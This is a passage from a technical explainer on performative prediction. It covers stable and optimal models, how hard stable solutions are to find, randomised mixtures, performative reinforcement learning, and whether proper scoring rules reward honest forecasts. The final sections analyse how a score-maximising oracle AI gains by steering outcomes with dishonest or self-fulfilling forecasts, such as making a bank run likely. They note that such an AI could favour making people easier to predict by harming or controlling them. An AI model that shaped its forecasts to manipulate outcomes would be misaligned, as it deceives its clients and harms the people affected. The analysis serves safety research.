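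The threshold case has no stable model. Let θ be a forecast between 0 and 1, scored by squared error, and suppose that the event is certain to happen if θ is below 1/2 and certain not to happen otherwise. A health agency might create such a case by vaccinating everyone whenever the forecast probability of an outbreak reaches 50%. A forecast of 1 prevents the outbreak, so retraining changes the forecast to 0. Then nobody is vaccinated, the outbreak happens, and retraining changes the forecast back to 1. The cycle repeats forever. On the graph, the reaction curve jumps from 1 to 0 at θ = 1/2 without touching the 45° line. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply either, because the curve isn't continuous.

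The threshold case still has an optimal forecast, which is exactly 1/2. This forecast prevents the outbreak and has a loss of 0.25, and every other forecast has a higher loss. A forecaster who minimises performative risk therefore announces a 50% chance of an outbreak that the announcement itself prevents.

A stable model can exist even when reactions to the forecast are strong. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists at any finite sensitivity if the loss is convex and continuous and the possible models form a closed and bounded set. The result does not cover the threshold case, because a jump has no finite sensitivity. It resembles Brouwer's theorem and, like that theorem, gives no method for finding the stable model. It also does not guarantee that the stable model is accurate. If the outcome is always one more than the forecast and no forecast may exceed 10, retraining raises the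 forecast to 10 and keeps it there, because 10 is the permitted forecast closest to the outcome of 11.

### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a credit-scoring simulation. They took records of 18,357 borrowers from a public dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted, and trained a standard classifier to predict default from ten features. In the simulation, applicants can adjust three of these features to look safer: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many property loans they hold. The adjustments don't affect whether they repay. A higher ε means these features are easier to change, so applicants change them more.

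Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was low and did not converge when ε was too high. In a two-feature version that could be plotted, the low-ε run ended close to the optimal model, while the high-ε run swung back and forth.

The simulation also suggests that the theory's conditions are stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation than refitting the model completely. It adjusts the model slightly to reduce its error on each new batch of data. Their guarantee for this method requires a lower sensitivity than the one for full retraining, and every value of ε in the experiment was too high to meet it. The method still converged at the lower values. But the researchers wrote the applicants' behaviour into the simulation themselves, as a smooth shift in proportion to the model's weights. The experiment therefore tests how retraining performs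 under that kind of reaction, but doesn't show whether real borrowers react that way.

### How much worse a stable model can be

When a stable model does exist, Perdomo and colleagues limit how far it can be from an optimal one:

‖θ_optimal − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

L is the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit. The bound holds for any strongly convex loss. Suppose that the optimal model is a distance r from the stable one. On the data that the stable model brings about, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss higher by at least γr²/2. Deploying the optimal model instead moves the data by at most εr, which can lower its loss by at most Lεr. This reduction must at least offset the increase, since the optimal model has the lowest loss on the data it brings about. Therefore γr²/2 ≤ Lεr, and dividing by r gives the bound r ≤ 2Lε/γ.

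For the coin, with θ limited to values that keep the forecast between 0% and 100%, L is 1 and the bound is 0.2. The actual distance between the stable and optimal models is about 0.08.

A stable model can be much worse than the best one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. The loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, and the data z always equal εθ. One could read θ as how hard a recommender pushes a genre and z as how much its audience has come to like that genre. The loss falls when the push matches the taste and rises with the effort of pushing.

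Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75. Retraining sets θ equal to the current z, which is three quarters of the previous θ, so θ shrinks towards the stable model at θ = 0. Putting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives a performative risk of −0.25θ², which is highest at the stable model. A recommender that starts at θ = 8 has a risk of −16, which rises to −9 after one round of retraining and to about −5 after two. Each round improves the fit to the latest data but increases the performative risk. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the optimal models are at the two ends, with a risk of −25. If it can range from −100 to 100, their risk is −2,500, and the gap between their risk and the stable model's risk of 0 keeps growing without limit as the range widens.

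This example is consistent with the bound because L depends on the range of permitted models. The loss contains the product θz, so a change in z matters more when θ is large, and L equals the largest permitted θ. With a limit of 10, the bound on the distance between the stable and optimal models is 2 × 10 × 0.75 = 15. The true distance is 10, and no permitted model is more than 10 from zero. Widening the range raises L in proportion, so the bound holds at every width but never rules anything out. It is informative only when Lε/γ is small compared with the range of models considered.

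The example is also consistent with the retraining theorem, which correctly guarantees convergence at ε = 0.75 but does not cover performative risk. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their ideas confirmed by a group that those ideas have shaped.

In their example, when ε is above γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, the performative risk is shaped like an upside-down bowl, and the stable model sits at the top, where the risk is highest. Below that value, they prove that the risk is an upright bowl with curvature of at least γ − 2εβ, provided that the distribution map meets one further condition. Roughly, the data from a model halfway between two others must never produce a higher loss than an even mix of the data from those two. The coin meets this condition, and the curvature of its risk is exactly 2 − 2 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. A forecaster could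 then find the optimal model by moving steadily downhill, but this requires measuring or modelling how the data respond to the forecast, which plain retraining never does.

The optimal recommender's advantage comes entirely from steering its audience. On the data the stable model produces, where z = 0, switching to θ = 10 would raise the loss from 0 to 50. The audience's change of taste then lowers it by 75, to −25. Whether the stable model is really worse depends on whether the people who set the objective value that change of taste.

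The coin's accurate forecast scored only slightly worse than the optimal one, but the gap can be much larger. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who may randomise can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even when the reaction function jumps. But such forecasts can have the highest possible performative risk. The man at the chasm is a simple case, because his chance of a successful leap equals his confidence. If he is 50% confident, he is exactly right, but his expected squared error is 0.25, the largest that any level of confidence could give him.

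## Can a stable solution be found when the world reacts strongly?

Retraining may fail to find a stable model once the factor εβ/γ, which later papers call ρ, reaches 1. The limit is looser if the model affects only some of the data. Lee and Zrnic show that the limit on sensitivity doubles when half the data come from a source the model can't influence.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once ρ is even slightly above 1, it is very unlikely that any search method, not just retraining, can find a stable solution both quickly and reliably.

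### Why the search is hard

The search is easy for a single forecast and a continuous reaction. The forecaster announces the midpoint of the possible range and sees whether the outcome lands above or below it. A correct forecast must exist on that side, so the forecaster can discard the other half. Ten announcements narrow the range about a thousandfold. A model with many parameters has no single "above" and "below", so this method doesn't work for it.

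The hardness result places the general problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be very slow to find. The standard picture is a maze of rooms joined by one-way doors. Each room has at most one door in and one door out, and the search starts in a room with a door out but none in. The path must end because returning to an earlier room would require another door into that room. Following the path will find the end, but a short description can specify a maze with more rooms than any computer could visit.

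A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class PPAD. One problem in this class is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, where no player gains by switching alone. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all games, and most computer scientists doubt one exists, though nobody has proved this.

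The proof by Anagnostides and colleagues disguises other problems as retraining. Take any continuous map T that sends each model to another model, and suppose someone wants a point that T leaves unchanged. Let the loss be squared error, so that retraining sets θ equal to the latest outcome, and let that outcome be

z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

where λ is a small positive number. Each round of retraining then moves the model a fraction λ of the way towards T(θ), so a model is stable exactly when T leaves it unchanged. If T has sensitivity L, the outcome has sensitivity of at most 1 + λL, which is as close to 1 as one likes. A fast way to find stable models just above the limit would therefore find fixed points of every such map, and Nash equilibria are fixed points of this kind.

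When λ is small, retraining barely moves any model, so a model can look almost stable even though T would move it a long way. Just above ρ = 1, the result therefore rules out only very precise solutions. To rule out rough ones as well, ρ has to exceed 1 by a fixed amount. Anagnostides and colleagues also give a fast method that works when ρ is very slightly above 1.

Finding a stable solution remains hard even when the outcomes depend linearly on the parameters. Without limits on the parameters, the problem would be a set of linear equations, which computers solve easily. But if each of 50 parameters must lie between 0 and 1, each could be at 0, at 1 or in between in a stable solution. That gives 3⁵⁰ possible patterns, or about 7 × 10²³, and no known method always finds the right one quickly.

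Anagnostides and colleagues prove part of the result without any assumption about PPAD. If a method can learn about the world only by trying a model and seeing what retraining would return, the number of trials it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

These are worst-case results, and real populations may be easier. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that the search may not be hard in the standard model, where people adjust their features to get a better decision from a classifier, but this is not yet known. A developer could bring ρ below 1 by adding a penalty that makes the loss curve more steeply, but that changes the problem and may remove the stable models that were worth finding.

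### Choosing at random among models

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by letting the forecaster choose a model at random each time. People respond to the model they actually face. A mixture μ is stable if, for every single alternative θ′,

E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with θ drawn from μ and z drawn from D(θ).

The stability gap is the amount by which the best alternative outperforms the mixture when both are evaluated on the data the mixture produces.

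The health agency that vaccinates everyone when the forecast reaches 50% has no stable forecast, but it can get close to one by mixing two forecasts. Suppose it uses a forecast below 50% half the time and one above 50% the other half. An outbreak always follows the low forecast and never follows the high one, so outbreaks happen half the time. The best constant forecast for those data is 50%, with a loss of 0.25.

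| Forecasts in the mixture | Loss of the mixture | Loss of a constant 50% on the same data | Stability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 49% and 51% | 0.2601 | 0.25 | 0.0101 |

Moving the two forecasts closer to 50% makes the gap as small as one likes, but never zero. A gap of zero would require a loss of exactly 0.25 every time, which only a forecast of 50% achieves. But if the agency always announced 50%, there would be no outbreaks, so a constant forecast of 0% would be perfect and the gap would still not be zero.

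Thresholds like this are common in practice. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin's public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff can get extra help. Actual graduation rates jump at the cutoff.

### Why low regret produces stability

A forecaster who doesn't know how the world reacts can still find a nearly stable mixture. Farina and Perdomo's method relies on regret, which is the forecaster's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight:

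Regret_T = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(z_t; θ).

An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round, Regret_T/T, shrinks towards zero even when an opponent picks each case after seeing the model. Farina and Perdomo prove that if such an algorithm produces the models θ₁ to θ_T, the mixture that picks each with equal probability has an expected stability gap of at most Regret_T/T.

1. A world that reacts to each model is just one possible opponent, so the regret guarantee still applies when z_t comes from D(θ_t).
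2. On the cases that actually occurred, the models' average loss is therefore at most Regret_T/T higher than that of any fixed alternative.
3. Stability concerns expected losses, while regret concerns the cases that happened to occur. But the algorithm settles on θ_t before the world produces z_t, so luck in each round averages out to zero. The bound on regret is then also a bound on the expected gap.

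Nothing in the argument depends on how D(θ) varies with θ, so reactions can be strong or sudden.

Suppose the health agency starts with a forecast of 0% and from then on announces the share of past seasons that had an outbreak. Its first eight forecasts are 0%, 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%, and later ones approach 50%. The average regret is 0.19 after 10 seasons, 0.025 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000. If the agency instead retrains on the latest season alone each time, its average regret stays near 0.75.

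Refitting to all past data in this way works for any strongly convex loss. The gap after T rounds is at most G²(1 + log T)/(2γT), where G is the steepest slope of the loss. Each round needs only one observed case. The bound has no separate term for the number of features, whereas the earlier guarantee for retraining needed a sample that grew exponentially with that number. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Farina and Perdomo show that gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each case, shrinks the gap at a rate of 1/√T.

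The guarantee covers the mixture of all the models, so a developer who deploys only the last one may not have a stable model. It also ensures little about individual forecasts. An outbreak is certain when the agency announces 49% and impossible when it announces 51%, so anyone who knew this pattern could predict every season perfectly from the announcement. This doesn't count against stability, because the alternatives must forecast without seeing which model the agency drew.

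The randomised forecasts that Perdomo had already shown how to find are also stable for yes-or-no outcomes, in cases where forecasts affect the outcome but not the features. They satisfy a condition called multicalibration, which requires forecasts to match outcomes on average under a whole collection of tests. For a forecast p, an outcome y and features x, each test c must satisfy

E[c(x, p)(y − p)] ≈ 0.

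To see why this leads to stability, compare p with an alternative forecast h(x) under squared error:

(y − h)² − (y − p)² = (p − h)² + 2(p − h)(y − p).

If the tests include p and h themselves, the last term averages to roughly zero. The remaining term is a square, which can't be negative, so the alternative does no better. The efficient version of Perdomo's result uses tests that vary continuously with the forecast. These tests give nearly the same value at 49% and 51%, so the agency's mixture nearly passes them, although it would fail a test that jumped at 50%.

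### Turning a mixture back into one model

A follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), gives a more direct reason why nearly stable mixtures exist. Its argument uses a game in which a developer chooses a mixture of models and a critic names an alternative model. If the critic goes first, the developer can deploy the critic's model, and the gap is zero. For convex losses, the minimax theorem implies that the developer does no worse by going first. So for any tolerance above zero, some mixture comes within that tolerance of matching every alternative at once.

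Convexity is necessary for the general guarantee. Farina and Perdomo show that with the loss 1 − (z − θ)², which falls as θ moves away from the outcome z, every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4. The guarantee doesn't cover large neural networks either, because their losses are not convex in their parameters.

The follow-up also reduces the number of models a developer has to try. A social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but launch only a few dozen new models a year. The new method deploys a model, measures the slope of its loss and uses it to rule out some of the remaining candidates. After enough rounds, it calculates how much weight each deployed model should get. The number of deployments grows roughly in proportion to d log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ is the gap the developer will accept. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method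 can do much better when τ is below 1/d. This greatly reduces the deployments needed for small models that require high precision, but a model with a million parameters could still need millions.

When reactions are mild, the developer can replace the mixture with a single model by averaging the parameters of its models. This works whenever ρ is at most 1, although the original retraining theorem gives no guarantee at exactly 1. The mixture must meet a slightly stronger condition, based on the slope of the loss at each of its models, and the new method produces mixtures that meet it. Replacing scattered models with their average brings a benefit that grows with the curvature γ, but it also changes the data, which does harm that grows with εβ. The benefit is at least as large as the harm when εβ is no larger than γ.

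The health agency can't use this shortcut because its reaction curve jumps. The average of 49% and 51% is 50%, which is not a stable forecast.

### Agents that act over time

A forecaster's choice affects one batch of data, but an agent that takes many actions can also affect which situations it meets later. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually giving later rewards less weight. The environment consists of rewards and transition probabilities, the chances that an action in one state leads to another state. In performative reinforcement learning, which Mandal introduced with Stelios Triantafyllou and Goran Radanovic in 2023, both can depend on the policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which change how pedestrians and other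 drivers behave.

Let M(π) be the environment that results from deploying policy π, and let V(π′ | M(π)) be the value of another policy π′ in that environment. Stability then means that, for every π′,

V(π | M(π)) ≥ V(π′ | M(π)).

Most earlier methods were designed to find stable policies, but Chen and Huang's is designed to find optimal ones, meaning those with the highest V(π | M(π)). It tries small variations of a policy to estimate how the policy's value changes once the environment has responded. They prove that it finds a nearly optimal policy if the environment responds smoothly and a bonus for random behaviour is large enough to outweigh that response.

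Mandal shows that when the world reacts strongly, whether mixtures solve the stability problem depends on which policy changes the test considers. A mixture is globally stable if no complete alternative policy would do better. It is locally stable if no small change to its existing policies would help, with each state weighted by how often those policies visit it. Mandal gives an algorithm that approaches local stability at a rate of 1/√T with no assumption about how the environment reacts. In each state, the algorithm shifts probability towards actions with higher long-run value, with larger shifts in states it visits more often.

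Global stability can be impossible even for mixtures. In Mandal's example, which the AI model Fable 5 generated, an agent chooses between two actions at each stage of a chain and gets a reward only if it survives to the end. In environment A, action 1 is always safe and action 2 is risky, and in environment B the reverse is true. The agent always faces the environment in which its policy does worse.

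Suppose there are ten stages and the risky action fails 20% of the time. An agent that chooses evenly at random survives each stage with probability 0.9 and the whole chain with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Now take a mixture of two nearly even policies, one leaning very slightly towards each action, so that each environment occurs half the time. At any one stage, the agent survives 90% of the time on average whichever action it takes, so changing the policy slightly gains almost nothing, and the mixture is almost perfectly locally stable.

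But an agent that always took action 1 would be certain to survive in environment A and would have a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of surviving in B. On the mixture's data it would survive 55% of the time, 20 points more than the mixture does. Every other mixture has the same problem. No policy survives more than 35% of the time in the environment it is given, while the survival rates of "always action 1" and "always action 2" average 55% in either environment. At least one of those two policies must therefore beat any mixture by 20 points or more.

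The advantage disappears with a single stage, because the survival rate is 90% under both approaches. Over several stages, survival is a product of probabilities, so the convexity that made mixtures work for forecasts is missing.

Mandal recovers approximate global stability by limiting how far the transition probabilities can move. Under this condition, called a bounded transition range, there is a fixed reference environment from which no policy moves the transition probabilities for any state and action by more than a total of R. They may jump suddenly within that range, and the rewards may change in any way. Another version of the algorithm, which doesn't weight states by visits, then brings the global gap down to at most

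δR/(1 − δ)³,

where δ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. If only the rewards react, R is zero and the gap can shrink to zero.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the agent plans further ahead. If δ is 0.9 and rewards are at most 1 per step, the total value can't exceed 10. With R = 0.01, the formula allows a gap of 9, so it guarantees almost nothing. The true limit on the gap may be much lower. For algorithms with a restricted number of trial runs, Mandal proves a lower bound of δR/(8(1 − δ)), about 0.011 here. With unlimited data, a two-stage version of the survival chain still leaves a gap proportional to R².

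### What a stability certificate covers

All of these tests evaluate an alternative on data that it did not cause. In the survival chain, the evenly random policy is the best one available, but it fails the test for global stability because always taking action 1 seems to raise survival from 35% to 55%. An agent that always took action 1 would face environment B and survive only 11% of the time.

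The test can also reject a forecast with a much better score. Perdomo proves that forecasts that match outcomes on average can have the highest performative risk, using an event whose true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. An even mixture of 50% and a forecast just above it is nearly stable, with a loss of about 0.25. Announcing 0% would give the event a 1% chance and reduce the loss to 0.01. But on the mixture's data, where the event happens half the time, a forecast of 0% has a loss of 0.5, so the test rejects it.

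Switching to the better-scoring forecast would not necessarily be an improvement. Suppose the event is a patient's recovery. Announcing 100% has the same loss as that forecast, 0.01, but gives the patient a 99% chance of recovering instead of 1%.

Farina and Perdomo's theorem holds however people react, whether the reactions are helpful or harmful. Suppose one school gives extra teaching to students with low forecasts, while another gives up on them. The same method would find a nearly stable mixture for each school, and you could not tell from the stability gaps which school was helping its students.

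## Do proper scoring rules reward honesty when forecasts change outcomes?

Under squared error, the coin forecaster scored better by overstating the chance of heads. This leaves open whether some other scoring rule would make the honest forecast score best. The answer matters a lot for oracle AI, a proposed kind of system that answers questions and makes forecasts but takes no other actions. People could rely on such a system only if its best-scoring answer were also its honest one.

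### Scores that make honesty pay

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, with higher numbers being better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q and announces p. Write S(p, q) for the score the forecaster then expects. The rule is proper if, for every p and q,

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q),

so that no other announcement beats the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other announcement does worse.

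Some natural rules fail this test. One such rule scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from saying 70%, but 0.7 from saying 100%. Under this rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by claiming certainty in whichever outcome they think is more likely.

The quadratic score is strictly proper. It is twice the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the announced probabilities. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.58 for announcing 70%, 0.56 for 80% and 0.40 for 100%. For a yes-or-no event, this score equals 1 minus twice the squared error from the coin example, so the two create the same incentives.

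The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper. Developers train large language models to predict text by minimizing the negative of this score. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% has an expected score of −0.61 for reporting 70% and −0.64 for reporting 80%. Reporting 100% has an expected score of minus infinity, because the forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of no rain, and the score would then be the logarithm of zero.

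The quadratic score shows most simply why honesty pays. For a yes-or-no event,

S(p, q) = q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

Like the coin's squared error, the expected score has one part that depends on how predictable the event is and another that depends on the forecast's accuracy. A weather forecaster can affect only the accuracy part, which is best when p = q.

Every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event has the same geometry. Plot the score that an honest forecaster expects, G(p) = S(p, p), against the probability p. The result is a curve that bends upwards everywhere. A forecaster who announces p when the truth is q expects the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at p:

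S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where g(p) is the slope of the curve at p. Since the curve bends upwards, each of these lines lies below it except at the point of contact, so honesty is best. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces this result to papers by McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy assumed neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. The assumption is needed because a curve that bends upwards everywhere is higher at one or both ends than in the middle, so a forecaster who can move q has a reason to move it towards a higher part of the curve. A designer can't remove that reason by flattening the curve, because without the bend the rule would no longer reward honesty.

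### When the only honest forecast loses

When a forecast affects the event, Oesterheld and colleagues call it honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after accounting for the announcement's effect. If the reaction function f(p) gives the forecaster's belief when p is announced, an honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. They assume that the forecaster knows this function and the client doesn't.

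Treutlein and Hudson give a short proof that, under a strictly proper rule, the honest forecasts are exactly the performatively stable ones. Let f(p) be the event's probability when p is announced. If we hold the probability fixed at f(p), the only best announcement is f(p). So p is the best announcement for the probability it brings about (performatively stable) exactly when f(p) = p (honest).

However, a forecaster who maximises the score takes into account how each forecast affects the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, and for any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a world where that probability is the only honest forecast but another forecast scores higher. They start with a world where the event's probability always equals the forecast, so the expected score of a forecast p is G(p). Because G is strictly convex, every forecast strictly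 between 0 and 1 scores lower than some other forecast. They then change the world slightly, so that the event's probability differs slightly from the forecast everywhere except at the chosen probability. If the change is small enough, the expected scores change so little that the other forecast still scores higher.

Suppose announcing a forecast p makes the event's probability f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06, so the only honest forecast is 60%. Under the quadratic score, announcing 60% earns an expected 0.52, while announcing 100% raises the probability to 96% and earns an expected 0.92. Repeated retraining would settle on 60% from any starting point because the probability changes by less than the forecast does, but a forecaster who maximises the score would not choose 60%.

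*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier account of the same research, explains the incentive by comparing the forecaster to a trader. Suppose a market sells tickets that each pay $1 if a certain candidate wins, and a trader who thinks the candidate has a 60% chance has bought all 60 tickets offered at 60 cents or less. Buying one more at 61 cents would attract attention and raise the candidate's chance to 60.5%. The trader would expect to lose half a cent on the new ticket but gain half a cent on each of the other 60. If the trader buys it, an observer who infers the trader's beliefs from the highest price paid will get them wrong.

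The same arithmetic applies to the coin, whose only honest forecast is 75%. Raising the forecast to 76% raises the true chance of heads to 75.2%. This makes the coin easier to predict, which adds about 0.002 to the expected quadratic score, while the inaccuracy subtracts about 0.0001. Near an honest forecast, the loss from inaccuracy grows with the square of the exaggeration, but the gain from moving the outcome grows in direct proportion to it. A small enough exaggeration therefore raises the expected score whenever there is any gain from moving the outcome.

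An honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% can be optimal only in two cases. In the first, the forecast is at the lowest point of the curve G, which is 50% for the quadratic score, where a slight change in the event's probability brings no benefit. In the second, the reaction function is flat around the forecast, so a slight exaggeration doesn't change the event's probability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the probability that an honest forecast meets either condition is zero. The theorem doesn't cover forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. For example, the man at the chasm is both honest and optimal when he is certain of success.

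### How large the error gets

The theorem says that the best forecast is almost never exactly honest, but a client can live with an error of a tenth of a percentage point. For a yes-or-no event, the size of the error follows from setting the slope of S(p, f(p)) to zero. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0% and 100%, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p).

The left side is the inaccuracy. On the right, f′(p) is the forecaster's influence, or how far the event's probability moves per unit of change in the forecast. The slope g(p) is the score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't, so it measures the forecaster's stake in the event. The term g′(p) measures how sharply the rule penalizes inaccuracy. The inaccuracy therefore grows with the forecaster's influence and stake, and shrinks as the penalty gets sharper.

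For the quadratic score, g(p)/g′(p) is p − 1/2. In the coin example, the influence is 0.2 and the optimal forecast is 83.3%, so the formula gives an error of 0.2 × 33.3, or 6.7 percentage points, which matches the overstatement found earlier. If influence never exceeds L, the error is at most L/2 under the quadratic score and at most about 0.22L under the logarithmic score.

In simulations where the event's probability changes linearly with the forecast, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors reach these limits for any influence up to 0.5. For example, if the influence is 0.5 and the honest forecast is 51%, announcing 100% earns the best quadratic score, even though the event then has only about a 75% chance of happening. Above 0.5, the largest errors shrink again because the event's probability follows the forecast more closely and no forecast can exceed 100%.

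A forecast can be fairly accurate and still be far from the honest one. When L is below 1, the distance to the honest forecast is at most the inaccuracy divided by 1 − L. In the example with influence 0.9, a forecast of 100% is off by only 4 points but is 40 points from the honest forecast of 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are reactions with L just below 1 where the only honest forecast is close to one end of the scale and the optimal forecast is close to the other.

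Chan reached similar conclusions by modelling two ways an event's probability can react to a forecast. In the "drift" model, the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as the coin's does. In the "reversion" model, confident forecasts push it towards 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day. Chan counts a forecast as honest if it matches the probability before any influence. Under either model, no strictly proper rule makes the honest forecast the best one to announce unless that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. In simulations, forecasters overstated their confidence under drift and understated it under reversion.

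Chan also added audits, which penalize the forecaster more the further the forecast is from the original probability. For the coin, with an original probability of 75%, an expected penalty equal to the squared gap lowers the optimal forecast from 83% to 78%. A penalty ten times as large lowers it to 75.5%, and no finite penalty removes the exaggeration entirely. Paying a fixed amount regardless of the outcome does remove it, because the audit is then the only incentive. But the auditor then needs an independent way to detect departures from the true probability, which is what the client wanted from the forecaster. Chan adds that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

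### The price of a stricter rule

Since the error depends on the ratio of stake to punishment, a designer can look for a rule that keeps this ratio small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues found one for yes-or-no events. If the slope is g(p) = e^(Kp), then g′(p) is K times g(p) at every p, so the error can't exceed L/K, which the designer can make as small as desired by raising K.

This rule makes accuracy far more valuable at some probabilities than at others. If L is 0.5, keeping the error below one percentage point requires K = 50. The penalty for a given misstatement then grows by a factor of e²⁵, or about 72 billion, between true probabilities of 25% and 75%. If a small misstatement costs the forecaster one cent at 25%, it costs about $720 million at 75%. Nobody could pay a human expert on that scale. An AI trained with such a rule would have little reason to learn to forecast well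 where the penalties are small.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect. To keep the error below ε, the punishment g′ must be at least L/ε times the stake g. But g′ is also the rate at which the stake grows as p rises, so a larger stake requires a larger punishment, which makes the stake grow faster. The unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even for probabilities between 25% and 75%.

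With three outcomes, even uneven stakes cannot make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any given amount of influence the forecast has on the outcome, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an error below some fixed level.

We can see why by treating a forecast of sun, cloud or rain as a point in a triangle whose corners are the three certainties. The scores for honest forecasts form a bowl-shaped surface above the triangle, and contour lines connect forecasts with equal honest scores. The proof constructs a world where misstating the forecast along a contour moves the true probabilities uphill. The forecaster's gain is proportional to the steepness of the surface. Misstating the forecast also causes a loss, but only because the uphill direction turns along the contour, and this loss is proportional to the steepness too. A contour around a wide region can't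 turn sharply everywhere, so the gain exceeds the loss on some stretch. Making the surface steeper increases both in the same proportion. With two outcomes, forecasts lie on a line and have no contour to move along, which is why the exponential rule works there.

The error that the theorem proves unavoidable is small. When the forecast only weakly influences outcomes, the construction gives an error of at least about 0.013 times the sensitivity of the outcomes to the forecast. The theorem rules out perfect scoring rules for three outcomes, but it does not rule out fairly good ones.

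Ordinary rules do much worse than this floor. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the quadratic score with five outcomes. For each outcome, they randomly drew the probabilities that would result if the forecaster announced that outcome as certain. A less certain forecast produced a mixture of these probabilities, weighted by the forecast. They generated 1,000 worlds and dropped 52 because the search for the best forecast took more than two minutes, which left 948.

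Error here is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between announced and true probabilities. The optimal forecasts had an average error of 0.100, about the same as overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. A quarter of them had errors above 0.138. The average distance from the optimal forecast to the honest one was 0.152.

Errors tended to be larger in worlds that reacted more strongly to the forecast. They were even more closely related to how far the honest forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal chances, which makes sense because the forecaster has more at stake when that distance is large. These averages describe worlds where only the forecast determines the probabilities. A real audience usually has other information, which would make the errors smaller, but the simulation can't show by how much.

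### Three honest forecasts of a bank run

So far, honesty has been the goal. The newspaper AI that forecasts a bank run shows why a client should want more than that. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, the chance of a run after an announced probability p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so these are the three honest forecasts. The quadratic scores follow from the function.

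| Announced chance of a run | Chance that follows | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

An AI that had to choose among the honest forecasts would avoid 60%, but it would have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, because both get the same score even though one of them very probably destroys the bank.

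If the AI may also choose dishonest forecasts, the tie no longer holds, and forecasting a run scores higher. The AI gets the highest score, about 0.89, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true chance of a run 94.6%. The best forecast at the low end is 3%, which scores 0.844. The scoring rule treats a run and no run alike, so the difference comes from how readers respond. Their response brings the true chance within 5.4 points of a 100% forecast, but only within 8.1 points of a 0% forecast.

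Switching to the logarithmic score makes the forecast more accurate, but a bank run is still very likely. Forecasting a run with 100% certainty is now too risky, so the forecast with the best expected score is about 97%, which leads to a run with a probability of about 94%.

Every strictly proper scoring rule favors some honest forecasts over others. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves that, for any honest forecast, either all higher honest forecasts score better, or all lower ones do, or both, so the middle one of three can never score best. If the rule treats the event and its opposite alike, the honest forecast furthest from 50% scores best. The paper also warns that a capable AI with this incentive would be dangerous, because people who are dead or under an AI's control are easier to predict.

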